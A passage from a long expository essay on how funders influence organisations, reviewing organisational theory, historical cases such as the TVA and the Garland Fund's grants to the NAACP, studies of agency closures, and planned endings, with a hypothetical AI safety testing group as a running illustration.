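Merton argued from anecdotes and other scholars' observations, without counting cases, so he showed how the process could work but not how often it happens. Unlike critics of donor influence, who usually expect an organisation to change too much, Merton expected it to change too little.

### Why reliable organisations resist change

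Michael Hannan and John Freeman, in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984), explained the same rigidity as a result of selection rather than of anyone's feelings. They argued that funders, customers and courts favour organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they did. Doing both requires routines that keep the work much the same from day to day, and those routines are hard to change. Because reliable organisations survive more often, the survivors tend to be those that resist change.

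Hannan and Freeman expected resistance to change to be greatest in an organisation's core, which includes its stated goals, form of authority and main technology. Changing the core makes an old organisation resemble a new one, with untested routines and uncertain support. Suppose new testing groups have a 20% chance of closing each year and ten-year-old groups have a 5% chance. If changing its mission raises an old group's risk to 20%, even a selfless director who thinks the new mission is better might decide that it doesn't justify four times the risk of closing.

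In this theory, an organisation is inert if it changes more slowly than its surroundings. A group that rewrites its methods every two years might be flexible in accounting but inert in AI, where models change within months. William Barnett and Glenn Carroll reviewed the available studies in 1995 and found mixed results on the theory's claim that changing an organisation's core makes it more likely to close.

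### Copying what funders and peers respect

A donor can rarely observe whether a testing group has made a catastrophe less likely, but can see its board, strategy document, publications and staff credentials. Meyer and Rowan, in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), used the word "myths" for a society's shared rules about what a proper organisation looks like. Organisations adopt the approved forms and gain legitimacy, resources and better prospects of survival, whether or not the forms help with the work.

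Because the forms may not suit the work, organisations often keep the two separate, which *Institutionalized Organizations* calls decoupling. The testing group might write an elaborate annual plan for its donors while its researchers decide from week to week what to test. Decoupling can protect good work from a funder's changing preferences. It also makes the documents an outsider can read poor evidence of what an organisation does, whether they are used to allege drift or to deny it.

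DiMaggio and Powell (2000), in *The iron cage revisited*, a reprint of their 1983 article, asked why organisations in the same field become so alike. They described three processes:

- coercive, as when a funder requires every grantee to report in the same way;
- mimetic, as when groups that do not know what works copy one that seems successful;
- normative, as when staff trained in the same profession bring the same standards to every employer.

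"The Iron Cage Revisited" (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) predicts that an organisation will grow more like the bodies it depends on, especially if its resources come from few sources. It also predicts more copying where goals are ambiguous and nobody is sure which methods work, as is the case in AI safety. Ten groups with one funder might all adopt the same vocabulary and research plan, even if the funder wanted variety.

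Some evidence supports the link between approval and survival. Jitendra Singh, David Tucker and Robert House reported in 1986 that voluntary social service organisations in Toronto were less likely to close if they had a charitable registration number or a listing in the community directory, though better-run organisations may also have been quicker to register. Similarity among grantees is even harder to interpret, because a funder may have chosen groups that were already alike.

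### What makes an organisation dependent

*The External Control of Organizations* (Pfeffer and Salancik, 1978) explains how suppliers gain power over the organisations that depend on them. It builds on the sociologist Richard Emerson's 1962 theory that the more A depends on B, the more power B has over A. Pfeffer and Salancik argued that an organisation's dependence on a supplier rises with the importance of the resource, the supplier's discretion over it, and the lack of alternatives.

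**Importance** depends partly on size, such as a donor's share of the budget, and partly on what Pfeffer and Salancik call criticality, meaning whether the organisation could keep working without the resource. Nienhüser (2008) points out in *Resource Dependence Theory* that a resource can be critical even if it makes up a tiny part of an organisation's costs. For example, an AI company may give a testing group free access to an unreleased model. The access does not appear in the group's accounts, but losing it could end the group's main work.

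**Discretion** is the supplier's freedom to decide who gets the resource and how they may use it. A donor who decides on funding every December has a great deal of discretion, while one who has signed an unconditional five-year grant has little until the renewal. A law that required AI companies to admit qualified testers would greatly reduce the companies' discretion, although access would be as important to the testers as before.

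**Lack of alternatives** depends on who else could supply the resource and how soon. If a group has six months of savings and the only other donor needs nine months to approve a grant, the group has no useful alternative, however generous that donor is.

Dependence is low if the resource matters little, the supplier has little discretion over it, or others could easily supply it. Pfeffer and Salancik gave no formula, but multiplying rough, invented scores between 0 and 1 illustrates the effect. A donor who supplies 80% of the budget (0.8 for importance) under a long contract (0.2 for discretion) and whom others could partly replace (0.5) scores 0.08. A company that supplies essential access (0.9), can withdraw it at will (1) and has few substitutes (0.9) scores 0.81. A list of donations may therefore miss the supplier with the most power.

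Organisations do not always comply with the demands of those they depend on. Pfeffer and Salancik listed ten conditions that make compliance more likely, including that the organisation knows of the demand and can meet it, that the supplier can see whether it has complied, and that the demand does not conflict with those of other suppliers. A donor can easily check the wording of a published report but can hardly check which tests the staff decided not to run. Explicit demands should therefore affect reports more than research plans, unless staff guess what the donor wants and act on it.

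Dependence also changes who has power inside the organisation. Pfeffer and Salancik expected the people who can deal with its most pressing problem to gain influence and to keep it after the problem has changed, perhaps by steering what information the organisation collects. In a 1974 study of a university, Pfeffer and Salancik found that departments that brought in important resources received more of the internal budget. In a group that depends on grants, the person who knows the donors may come to decide what the researchers do.

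Pfeffer and Salancik saw the choice of executives as the main way outsiders control an organisation. Powerful people prefer leaders who will preserve their power, and they tend to favour people with backgrounds like their own. An organisation can therefore change course without anyone in it changing their mind. For example, a board that needs a donor's goodwill appoints a director whom the donor trusts, and the director then acts on views they held long before the appointment.

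### Measuring concentration of funding

A common way to measure how far an organisation relies on a few donors is to square each donor's share of its income and add the results:

H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

With shares of 80%, 10% and 10%, H is 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66. It is 0.33 with three equal donors and 1 with a single donor. Dividing 1 by H gives the number of equal donors that would produce the same concentration. For the group with shares of 80%, 10% and 10%, that number is about 1.5, although its website lists three donors.

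Even three equal donors may count as fewer than three. Suppose each donor's giving varies by the same percentage from year to year, with a variance of v, and let r be the correlation between any two donors. When r is 0, their fortunes are unrelated, and when r is 1, they rise and fall together. The variance of the group's income, as a proportion of that income, is then

v × [H + r(1 − H)]

The H in the brackets comes from each donor's separate ups and downs, and r(1 − H) comes from the movements they share. The whole bracket can serve as an adjusted measure of concentration.

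| Donors' shares | Correlation | Adjusted concentration | Equivalent number of independent equal donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80/10/10 | 0 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| 80/10/10 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.2 |
| Three equal | 0 | 0.33 | 3.0 |
| Three equal | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| Three equal | 0.9 | 0.93 | 1.1 |

If the correlation between donors' gifts is 0.5, a group with three equal donors is about as exposed as the 80/10/10 group with unrelated donors. This could happen if all three donors held much of their wealth in shares of AI companies. If the shares lost half their value and each donor halved their gift, the group would lose half its income, compared with a sixth if only one donor did so.

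The adjusted figure measures the risk of losing money, not a donor's bargaining power. Three donors whose fortunes move together may disagree about everything else, so a group that offends one of them can still turn to the other two. But if all three follow the same adviser, one unfavourable opinion from that adviser could cost the group all its funding, even when the donors' fortunes are unrelated. Shared shareholdings are more worrying than either case if they also make the donors all want mild test results.

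### How well dependence predicts compliance

Nienhüser reviewed several tests of the theory. In a 1972 study of Israeli managers, Pfeffer found that managers were more willing to meet the state's demands when their company made a larger share of its sales to the state. Salancik found in 1979 that American companies that relied more on government contracts responded more to government demands for equal treatment of women. Judith Saidel's 1991 survey of more than 80 non-profit organisations and 73 state agencies found that organisations had more influence when they controlled resources that mattered to the other side.

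Nienhüser concluded that the evidence confirmed the theory well, but Wry et al. (2013), in *More than a Metaphor*, cite Pfeffer's introduction to the 2003 edition of the book for the view that the theory was "little more than an appealing metaphor". Both judgements are defensible. Many studies have found the expected correlations, but much of the work concerns mergers and company boards, which have little to do with whether a grant changes a charity's conclusions.

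The studies closest to that question have weaknesses too. The Israeli managers were responding to hypothetical demands, so they could agree without having to act. Managers at a company that sells mostly to the state may also have sympathised with the state before the company won the contracts. There is fairly good evidence that dependence and compliance are correlated, but weaker evidence that dependence causes compliance.

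### How organisations resist

Pfeffer and Salancik thought organisations could resist outside pressure. Giving in can be a poor strategy, because others see that pressure worked and try it themselves. An organisation can instead hide information, influence the criteria by which others judge it, find new suppliers, or try to weaken the party making the demand. But as Nienhüser notes, they illustrated these options without deriving when an organisation would choose each one.

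Christine Oliver's *Strategic Responses to Institutional Processes* (1991) tried to fill that gap. It distinguished five responses, illustrated here with a donor who wants a milder report from the testing group.

| Response | What the testing group might do |
|---|---|
| Acquiesce | Write the milder report |
| Compromise | Soften the summary but publish all the results |
| Avoid | Use the donor's favourite terms in public and leave the research alone |
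| Defy | Publish the original report and explain why |
| Manipulate | Invite the donor's adviser onto the board, or try to change what donors expect of a good report |

Oliver predicted more resistance when an organisation depends little on the party making the demand, when several parties want incompatible things, and when the demand conflicts with the organisation's goals or restricts its freedom. She expected more compliance when the law backs the demand or when most organisations like it have already complied. Sincere belief in the mission therefore matters in her account, because a demand that plainly conflicts with the mission is more likely to be resisted. A series of small requests may meet much less resistance if none of them seems to threaten the mission.

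The responses are also hard for outsiders to tell apart. Avoidance can look like compliance to anyone who reads only the public documents. Bringing the donor's adviser onto the board may win the donor over, or it may end in the co-optation that Philip Selznick described.

A donor may also need the group. Tiziana Casciaro and Mikołaj Piskorski argued in 2005 that Pfeffer and Salancik had combined power imbalance and mutual dependence, which should be separate. Power imbalance is the difference between each side's dependence on the other, and mutual dependence is the sum. If a group's dependence on its foundation is 0.8 and the foundation's dependence on the group is 0.1, the imbalance is 0.7 and the mutual dependence is 0.9. If the foundation's dependence rises to 0.6, the imbalance falls to 0.2 while mutual dependence rises to 1.4.

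Casciaro and Piskorski tested the distinction on mergers between American public companies in different industries from 1985 to 2000. Mutual dependence made mergers more likely, while imbalance made them less likely, plausibly because the stronger company already has good terms and little reason to give them up. The study covered companies, not charities, but a foundation can also depend on its grantees. If its staff have recommended $10 million in grants to a testing group over five years and the group fails, they must explain the decision to the donor, and they can postpone that by renewing the grant.

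This would give the grantee more freedom to publish unwelcome results, but it would also give both sides a reason to ignore signs that the work is not useful. There is some related evidence for the first effect. In 1980, Keith Provan, Janice Beyer and Carlos Kruytbosch studied non-profit agencies and the umbrella organisation that financed them, and found that agencies with strong links to the local community had more power over their funder. The idea that funders keep supporting weak grantees to justify earlier grants is plausible but mostly conjecture.

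### From a grant to political pressure

Together, these theories describe how a grant can lead to lobbying without any improper request from the donor. Suppose a foundation gives the testing group $2 million a year. The group hires 12 people, who sign leases and move their families. When it hires more, it prefers applicants who share the outlook that won the grant. A researcher thinks of a study that might embarrass the foundation's other grantees, but does not propose it because it would probably be turned down. The group's next application describes AI risk mainly as a shortage of testing, because the foundation pays for testing. Two years later, legislators ask for advice on AI, and the group recommends a law requiring every large developer to hire an outside tester.

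| Link | Supporting evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Money becomes salaries | Budgets show it directly, and Michels described paid officials replacing part-time volunteers | Well evidenced |
| The group hires people who fit | Research on companies finds that leaders favour people like themselves | Good for companies, thinner for charities |
| Staff do not propose unwelcome projects | A few histories, such as the heart-drug researchers who lost industry contracts | Mostly conjecture |
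| The group describes the problem in fundable terms | Theories of legitimacy predict it, but sincere changes of view look the same | Plausible, with little direct evidence |
| The group lobbies for rules that require its services | Historical cases of beneficiaries who organised to defend a programme | Lobbying is well evidenced, the financial motive usually is not |

The third link is the hardest to study, because a project that nobody proposed leaves no record. Researchers could ask staff confidentially about ideas they had dropped, or compare a group's proposals before and after it gained independent funding. Until someone does this for grant-funded groups, a critic who claims that a donor's money has suppressed research is mostly guessing, and so is a director who replies that no donor has ever vetoed a project.

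A path with several plausible links can still be improbable as a whole. If each of the five links had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole path would have a 33% chance. The lobbying could also happen without the middle links if the foundation selected a group that already wanted mandatory testing.

One way to judge a group's motives is to see how it responds to a law that would serve its stated purpose but give the work to someone else. If legislators proposed to have government employees do all safety testing, a testing group that cared only about safety would judge the plan by how good the tests would be. If the group opposed the plan without a technical reason, that would suggest it was defending its income. This method is imperfect because people who are good at a job often believe, sometimes correctly, that others would do it worse.

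### Do institutions preserve the problems they solve?

A popular maxim goes further than any of these theories: "Institutions will try to preserve the problem to which they are the solution." Barry Popik's *Institutions will try to preserve the problem* traces it to a talk by the technology writer Clay Shirky at a conference in Austin, Texas, in March 2010. The writer Kevin Kelly named it the Shirky Principle soon afterwards.

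In *The Shirky Principle*, a post on The Technium, Kelly softens the maxim by writing that organisations often perpetuate their problem "inadvertently", which removes the suggestion of a deliberate plan. He also broadens it to "every entity". His main example is trade unions, which arose to protect workers from management. He argues that companies now feel they need managers to offset the unions, so each side keeps the other going. However, he does not compare these companies with those that have no unions, which also have managers.

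Another common illustration is colonial Hanoi, where the French authorities paid a bounty for killing rats. Effectiviology's *The Shirky Principle* quotes the historian Michael Vann's account of health inspectors who discovered that people in the suburbs were raising rats to collect the money. The case is good evidence that a badly designed payment can make a problem worse, but poor evidence for the maxim, because the authorities wanted fewer rats and it was the private suppliers they paid per rat who preserved the problem.

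The maxim does not always hold. The World Health Organization's smallpox programme employed people to fight a disease, and they helped to eradicate it. Many organisations also have little power over the problem that keeps them in work. A small AI testing group cannot make the world's models more dangerous, even if that would help it raise money, whereas a fire brigade could in principle discourage people from installing smoke alarms.

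A narrower version of the claim is more credible. An organisation may be slow to notice that its problem has shrunk, or may prefer a treatment that continues for years to a cure that would end its work. The pride of craft described by Merton or the worries about livelihoods described by Michels could produce this behaviour without anyone wishing the problem to last. For example, the testing group might study how to run better tests every year without ever studying how to build models that need less testing. That choice would support the narrower claim only if the second line of research looked promising and the group had the skills to pursue it. Otherwise, the group may simply be doing the work it is good at.

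## Case histories and counts of organisations that closed or carried on

### Two organisations that lost their purpose

In April 1955, researchers announced that Jonas Salk's vaccine protected children against polio. American polio cases fell from about 58,000 in 1952 to fewer than 6,000 in 1957. The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, which had financed Salk's work, soon had much less to do. It had helped to reduce polio rather than preserve the problem, and it had to decide what to do next.

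President Franklin Roosevelt founded the March of Dimes, which has officially used that name since 1979, in 1938. It relied on small gifts from a very large number of donors. According to its own history, listeners across the country answered a radio appeal by sending dimes straight to the White House. No single donor could therefore order the foundation to continue or to stop. The pressure to continue came from inside, from paid staff and from local chapters full of volunteers who believed in the work and enjoyed it.

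In *The Volunteers* (1957), the sociologist David Sills studied volunteers at the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis. Many of them already thought of the foundation as a way for ordinary people to fight disease in general, and Sills expected it to find a new purpose. In 1958 it took up birth defects and arthritis, an example of goal succession. The case is stronger evidence than most because Sills published his expectation before anyone knew the outcome.

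It is harder to say whether the public gained. The foundation had grown up around one infectious disease that a vaccine could prevent, whereas birth defects include many disorders with different causes. Virginia Apgar, the physician who took charge of the new programme, almost refused the job because she doubted that anything could be done. The foundation later campaigned for women to take folic acid, which prevents some serious defects of the brain and spine. A new charity would also have needed years to build a comparable network of volunteers. But the donors of 1958 might have done more good by giving to something else, and the foundation had no reason to raise that possibility with them.

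The Townsend movement lost its supporters even though its goal had not changed. Francis Townsend, a California doctor, proposed in 1933 that the government pay $200 a month to every retired American over 60, on condition that they spent it within the month. Clubs formed across the country to support the plan, with perhaps two million members at their peak. Then Congress passed the Social Security Act of 1935, which promised much smaller pensions but made the plan somewhat less urgent, and the economy slowly recovered. Members gradually left, and the movement lost their dues.

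In a 1955 study of what happens to an organisation after its movement fades, Messinger found that the Townsend leaders were selling vitamins and other branded products to raise money. The remaining clubs attracted people with card games and dances. The pension plan was still the official purpose, but in practice the aim had become keeping the organisation going. This is goal displacement but not capture, because no donor or government had asked for the change.

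The Townsend clubs' goal displacement should be dated later than 1935, because they still had reason to campaign for larger pensions while they could influence Congress. The first Social Security pensions, paid in 1940, were often little more than $20 a month. The sociologist Edwin Amenta argues in *When Movements Matter* (2006) that pressure from the clubs helped to make American old-age benefits more generous. By the 1950s the clubs, which sold vitamins, had lost their influence over Congress and were no longer much use to pensioners who wanted a larger pension.

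### The Tennessee Valley Authority and the farm colleges

Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) is the original study of co-optation. Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to build dams, sell cheap electricity and develop a poor region covering parts of seven southern states. Private power companies fought it in the courts for years, and it had opponents in Congress, which funded it, so it badly needed local support in the valley.

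The TVA's leaders announced that they would work through existing local institutions, and called this "grass roots" democracy. In practice they handed much of the farm programme, including the distribution of a new fertiliser, to the state agricultural colleges and the county agents who advised farmers on the colleges' behalf. The TVA paid for the extra staff. The colleges had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a powerful lobby that mostly represented better-off farmers.

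Selznick, who did fieldwork at the TVA during the Second World War, found that the agency's own agricultural staff came to act as the colleges' representatives inside it. They helped keep the federal Soil Conservation Service, which the colleges saw as a rival, out of the valley. They gave little support to the Farm Security Administration, which helped poor tenants, and the programme largely passed over the Black agricultural colleges. The TVA first planned to buy wide strips of land around its reservoirs for public use. Under pressure from its agriculturalists it bought much less, and private owners kept land that the new lakes had made more valuable.

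In return, the Farm Bureau defended the TVA in Washington. Selznick called this informal co-optation, in which an organisation gives some real power to a group that could otherwise threaten it. In formal co-optation, outsiders receive a visible role and some of the responsibility but little power. Many of the valley's local farm associations were co-opted in this second way.

Although the TVA was the funder and the colleges were its grantees, it was the TVA that changed its policy. The scarce resource was political support, which the colleges and their allies controlled.

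Selection also explains part of it. Harcourt Morgan, one of the TVA's first three directors, had been president of the University of Tennessee, which ran that state's agricultural extension service. He already held the colleges' outlook when Roosevelt appointed him, so he did not get it from the TVA's alliance with them, and he then hired others like him. *Power Plays*, a later reanalysis of Selznick's account of the TVA's early years, puts more emphasis on open conflict within the New Deal and on what it calls "ruthless domination". Selznick's evidence on what the agriculturalists did is detailed, but he had no TVA without the alliance to compare it with. Such a TVA might have protected more land and more tenants, or Congress might have broken it up.

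### The Garland Fund and the NAACP

The best-documented accusation that a donor redirected a campaign comes from the American civil rights movement. Francis argues in *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019) that the American Fund for Public Service, usually known as the Garland Fund, shifted the focus of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) from racial violence to school segregation. She calls this process movement capture.

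Charles Garland, a young man who objected to private property, had refused an inheritance of about $1 million. Roger Baldwin, the founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, persuaded him to accept it and give it away. The Garland Fund opened in 1922, and Garland instructed it not to use its money to control anybody's policy. The NAACP relied mainly on its members' contributions, and no foundation or large donor had given it $1,000 or more. The Fund's first grant to it, $2,500 in 1922, helped pay for newspaper advertisements supporting a federal anti-lynching bill.

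Francis read the minutes of the NAACP's board from 1911 to 1940 and coded them by subject. In every year until 1931, racial violence received more attention than labour, education or voting. Attention to education then rose sharply. She attributes the shift to a change at the Fund, whose directors decided in May 1929 to stop accepting applications and finance only projects that board members or their committees sponsored. The civil rights committee had three members: Morris Ernst, who was the Fund's treasurer, Lewis Gannett, and James Weldon Johnson, who led the NAACP and was the only Black director the Fund ever had.

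Later that year the committee proposed to give the NAACP about $300,000 for a legal campaign. The smallest item in the budget was $10,000 for work against lynching. In 1930 the board approved a reduced plan by six votes to five. It offered $100,000 for lawsuits over schools, railway cars, juries and housing, and no longer included racial violence.

Letters from March 1930 suggest that the NAACP did not write this plan freely. Morris Ernst complained that Walter White, Johnson's colleague at the NAACP, was taking too long over the proposal. White answered that he and others found Ernst's wishes "rather hazy", but that if Ernst would be specific, "I will give you what you want." When White sent the draft, he said he had "no pride of authorship". Francis interprets White's delay as quiet resistance by someone who could not risk refusing.

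The historian John Fabian Witt disagreed with Francis, and the two published an exchange. According to Dan Ernst's summary, *Francis and Witt on the NAACP and the Garland Fund* (2020), Witt argued that the NAACP's leaders had subtly co-opted the Fund and used its money for an agenda they already had.

Francis describes education as one of the Fund's two favourite causes, alongside labour. But Witt (2020), in draft chapters of his book on the Fund, found that the directors refused from the start to pay for children's schooling. Baldwin wrote in 1925 that Black education was "a little out of our field". The directors preferred to fund workers' education, at labour colleges and in union classes, which took about a fifth of the Fund's money. If Witt is right, the Fund had no existing preference for Black schools to impose.

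In Witt's account, the idea came from the NAACP. W. E. B. Du Bois, who edited its magazine, applied in 1924 for money to study the inequality of southern schools. Most of the directors cared mainly about organised labour, so he and Johnson told them that better schools would help Black workers to organise. Johnson had little choice but to make this argument, because the board was growing reluctant to support anything outside the labour movement.

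Lynching had also become less common. The NAACP counted 61 lynchings in 1922 and 28 in 1923, and Johnson credited the advertising campaign for the fall. By 1926 the NAACP had decided not to spend all of the Fund's anti-lynching money, and so had put part of it into savings. This weakens the claim that only a lack of money stopped the NAACP from doing more, but does not refute it. In a 1924 memo for the Fund, written when the numbers were already falling, Johnson still ranked lynching first among five recommendations and school funding last.

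The donor was also divided. Witt (2022), in *Garland’s Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History*, reports that Garland thought the gifts to the NAACP insufficiently radical. Baldwin and the board's Communists opposed the 1930 grant. The stock market crash destroyed much of the Fund's wealth, and the NAACP eventually received barely $30,000. Francis shows that this shortage, rather than any instruction, reduced four subjects to one. Charles Hamilton Houston, the NAACP's own lawyer, decided in the mid-1930s that the remaining $10,000 could not support national campaigns on both schools and transport, and he chose schools.

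The letters are good evidence that Morris Ernst influenced the proposal, but weaker evidence that the NAACP would otherwise have kept lynching at the top of its agenda for another decade. The timing in the minutes is consistent with influence, but the fall in lynchings and the Depression came at about the same time, and there is no similar organisation without the grant to compare it with. The NAACP also continued to campaign against lynching, lobbying for new bills throughout the 1930s. The House of Representatives passed one in 1937 and another in 1940.

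The NAACP and its legal arm carried on suing over schools until they won *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954, long after the Fund had run out of money and closed. This can be read in two ways, and both could be true. Witt's supporters can take it as a sign that the campaign was the NAACP's own. Francis's supporters can answer that a small grant at the right moment had put lawyers in charge, and that, as Pfeffer and Salancik argued, people who gain influence by solving one problem tend to keep it.

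Witt has since given up his half of the original argument. In *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part 2)* (Witt, 2025), a commentary on his book *The Radical Fund*, he calls the relationship neither capture nor co-optation "but instead mutual remaking". In his account, Black organisations learned about organising from the unions, and the unions learned how much white workers' racism was harming them. This is believable as history but harder to test than either of the claims it replaces, because almost any two organisations that work together for ten years will have changed each other somewhat.

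### A funder leaves nuclear security

The John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation was the largest private funder of work on nuclear weapons policy. It gave about $231 million in grants between 2014 and 2020, and in some years it supplied close to half of all philanthropic money in the field. In 2021 it confirmed that it would make its last grants and leave the field by the end of 2023.

The foundation had aimed to end the production of material for nuclear weapons and reduce existing stocks. After an outside evaluation, it could see no realistic way to achieve this. Many people in the field thought this was a poor reason to leave, because arms control was in trouble and the goal was no less important for being harder to reach.

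MacArthur gave its grantees final grants and a couple of years' notice, and the grantees looked for other donors. The Carnegie Corporation of New York was the obvious candidate. Some turned to newer donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where gifts do the most good. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors in that movement, hired Carl Robichaud, who had run Carnegie's nuclear grants, and started a fund for nuclear weapons policy. New donors could not quickly replace all of MacArthur's funding, so some programmes shrank.

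In resource dependence terms, the field had relied on one supplier with great discretion and few substitutes. A critic would expect its researchers to adopt the new donors' concerns, such as by writing less about treaties and more about the small chance of a war that kills most of humanity. If they did, only a study that followed individual researchers through the change, including those who left, could separate influence from selection. Even then, MacArthur's departure is not a perfect natural experiment, because the foundation left partly out of disappointment with what the work had achieved.

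### Why counts of surviving agencies disagree

Scholars chose to study the TVA, the Townsend clubs and the NAACP because something striking had happened to them. Few people write a book about a charity that took a grant and carried on as before, or about one that finished its work and closed. Case histories chosen this way can show how an organisation drifts or survives, but not how often. To measure how often, researchers have to start with a list of organisations drawn up before the outcome and find out what happened to each.

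The political scientist Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) traced 175 units that existed within the executive departments of the US government in 1923. By 1973, 148 of them (85%) still existed, a rate of about one closure a year for every 300 agencies. The book became the standard evidence that government agencies almost never close.

In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), David Lewis came close to the opposite conclusion. He found that 62% of American agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had ended by the end of 1997.

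Both results can be right if the researchers followed different agencies. For example, a government might have 100 old agencies, of which 10 close over the next 50 years, and create 100 new ones in the same period, of which 60 close. A researcher who followed only the old agencies would report that 90% survived, while one who followed only the new ones would report that 60% closed. Neither would report the closure rate for all 200 agencies, which is 35%.

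Kaufman's method could not detect an agency that began after 1923 and ended before 1973, because it would be on neither list. This left out most of the temporary bodies of the New Deal and the Second World War. Many of his 175 agencies were also already decades old in 1923, and young agencies are more likely to close. Daniel Carpenter and Lewis estimated in 2004 that the risk peaks about five years after an agency's creation. Kaufman also left out the military departments and the independent commissions, so his figure describes only part of the government.

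Counts of organisations that died depend as much on the definition of death as on the sample. Kaufman treated an organisation as alive for as long as there was an unbroken boundary around its people, even if its name and duties changed. In 1923 the US Weather Bureau belonged to the Department of Agriculture. It moved to the Department of Commerce in 1940 and became the National Weather Service in 1970. It never died under Kaufman's rule, but it would count as dead under a stricter rule that treats a new name and a new parent department together as an ending, even though the same people went on forecasting the weather. Government AI institutes that have changed their names and duties raise the same difficulty.

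Kaufman's 85% does not separate agencies that were still useful, as the Weather Bureau was, from those that someone defended. Lewis's results are more informative about causes. Agencies faced a higher risk of termination when their political opponents came to power, for example when the presidency passed to a different party from the one that held it when they were created. In 2010, Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell found something similar for federal spending programmes, which were more vulnerable when the party balance in Congress moved away from what it was when they were enacted. So agencies do close, but not necessarily because their work is done, and having powerful opponents may put an agency at more risk than being useless does.

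Charities are harder to count, since small ones can close without anyone recording why. Mark Hager and colleagues traced non-profit organisations that had closed in the Minneapolis–St Paul area and, in 1996, reported the reasons people gave. Many cited shortages of money and staff, but some said their organisation had completed its mission. People may prefer to explain their own organisation's closure that way, so these answers probably overstate the number of real successes.

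### Endings that someone planned

The history of American military base closures shows how hard it can be to overcome concentrated defenders. Each base supports thousands of local jobs, while the saving from closing it is spread over all taxpayers, which makes it a clear example of Olson's problem. Members of Congress protected their own bases and helped their colleagues do the same. After Congress tightened the rules on closing bases in 1977, the Pentagon closed no major base for about a decade.

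In 1988 Congress tried a different procedure, in which an independent commission would draw up a list of bases to close. In the version used from 1991, the Pentagon proposed the list, the commission revised it, and the president had to accept or reject all of it. The closures then went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution against the entire list within 45 days, so no member could save a single base by trading votes.

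If a closure list names bases in 30 districts, the members for those districts will vote against it, but the other 405 members of the House have nothing to lose, and some have just learned that their own bases are safe. In 2005 the House voted 324 to 85 against blocking that year's list. Five rounds between 1988 and 2005 closed more than 100 major bases. The legislature used an all-or-nothing vote to stop its own members from protecting spending, whereas Niskanen's bureaus used an all-or-nothing offer to get more money out of the legislature. Congress must still agree to each round, however, and since 2005 it has turned down repeated Pentagon requests for another.

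A sunset law closes an agency on a fixed date unless the legislature votes to renew it, so the agency's defenders have to win a vote rather than prevent one. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and 35 other states followed within about five years. The results were modest. By 1990, according to a survey by Richard Kearney, a dozen states had repealed or suspended their laws, partly because reviewing every agency took legislators a lot of time. Texas, which kept its system and gave it a permanent staff, has abolished about 40 agencies since 1977 and merged or transferred some 50 more.

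A sunset law's deadline does not change who cares about the agency. When a licensing board for barbers comes up for renewal, the barbers attend the hearing and their customers do not. Sunset laws seem to work best when somebody has already decided that the agency should close. The Civil Aeronautics Board closed at the end of 1984, the date Congress had set six years earlier, but by then the airlines had been competing for years and the board's own leaders had favoured its abolition.

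A donor can also set a closing date. Julius Rosenwald, who made his fortune at the retailer Sears, required his fund to spend everything within 25 years of his death, and it closed in 1948, 16 years after he died. Chuck Feeney's Atlantic Philanthropies gave away about $8 billion and dissolved in 2020. In 2025 Bill Gates announced that the Gates Foundation would close by the end of 2045. Foundations have an advantage because they need no one's approval to close, and their staff know the closing date when they take the job. The grantees suffer most of the harm, as MacArthur's did.

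The Garland Fund was meant to be temporary. Garland wanted the money distributed as fast as the directors could find reliable recipients, but the Fund held bank shares in a booming market, and Baldwin recalled that they "increased faster than we could give away income and principal". The Fund lasted until 1941. Witt notes that for most of its life it had no full-time staff, only volunteer directors and a part-time stenographer. Nobody's livelihood depended on it, so Michels's reason for keeping an organisation going did not apply. But the directors were also detached enough to lose interest before the money was gone, and Witt found that the last few thousand dollars fell largely under the control of a Soviet spy.

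Campaign groups seldom close when they win, but Freedom to Marry did. The lawyer Evan Wolfson founded it in 2003 to win marriage for same-sex couples throughout the United States. The Supreme Court granted this in June 2015, and the group shut down early in 2016. Its goal was in its name, and anyone could see when it had been reached. Wolfson had said in advance that the group would close. Donors had given money specifically for the marriage campaign, and the pooled fund through which several foundations supported it was also ending. Staff who wanted to stay in the wider movement could look for work at larger organisations with broader aims. Most of these conditions are missing for a group that aims to reduce poverty or make a technology safe, because no court ruling can complete its work.

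Closing can also be the wrong decision. The Empire State Pride Agenda, a gay and transgender rights group in New York, announced in December 2015 that it would disband because it had achieved its main goals. Other activists objected that transgender people in the state still had no statutory protection, which they gained only in 2019. In 2022, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the Supreme Court should reconsider its 2015 ruling on same-sex marriage. Congress responded by passing the Respect for Marriage Act, and other organisations did the lobbying that Freedom to Marry would once have led.

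## Statistical studies that follow money to conduct

Francis and Witt disagree about what the NAACP would have done without the Garland Fund's money, and a single case cannot settle that. With records of thousands of grants, researchers can compare an organisation's conduct just after a payment with its conduct at other times, or with that of similar organisations that received nothing. These comparisons are weaker than experiments because donors still choose where the money goes, but the better ones rule out many innocent explanations and estimate the size of the effect.

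### Grants and comments on American regulations

American federal agencies must publish most proposed rules, invite public comments and consider them before deciding. Both companies and nonprofits comment, and officials may trust charities, campaign groups and research institutes more because these groups have no profits at stake. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) examined whether corporate donations affect what these nonprofits tell the agencies.

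The researchers collected comments that organisations submitted on rules between 2003 and 2016, and matched them to tax records of grants from the charitable foundations of large American companies. The sample included 892 companies that had commented on at least one rule, 532 of which had a foundation, and 11,002 nonprofits that had received a grant and commented at least once. For each pairing of a company with a nonprofit, the researchers recorded whether both commented on the same rule in a given year, and whether the company's foundation had given the nonprofit money in that year or the year before.

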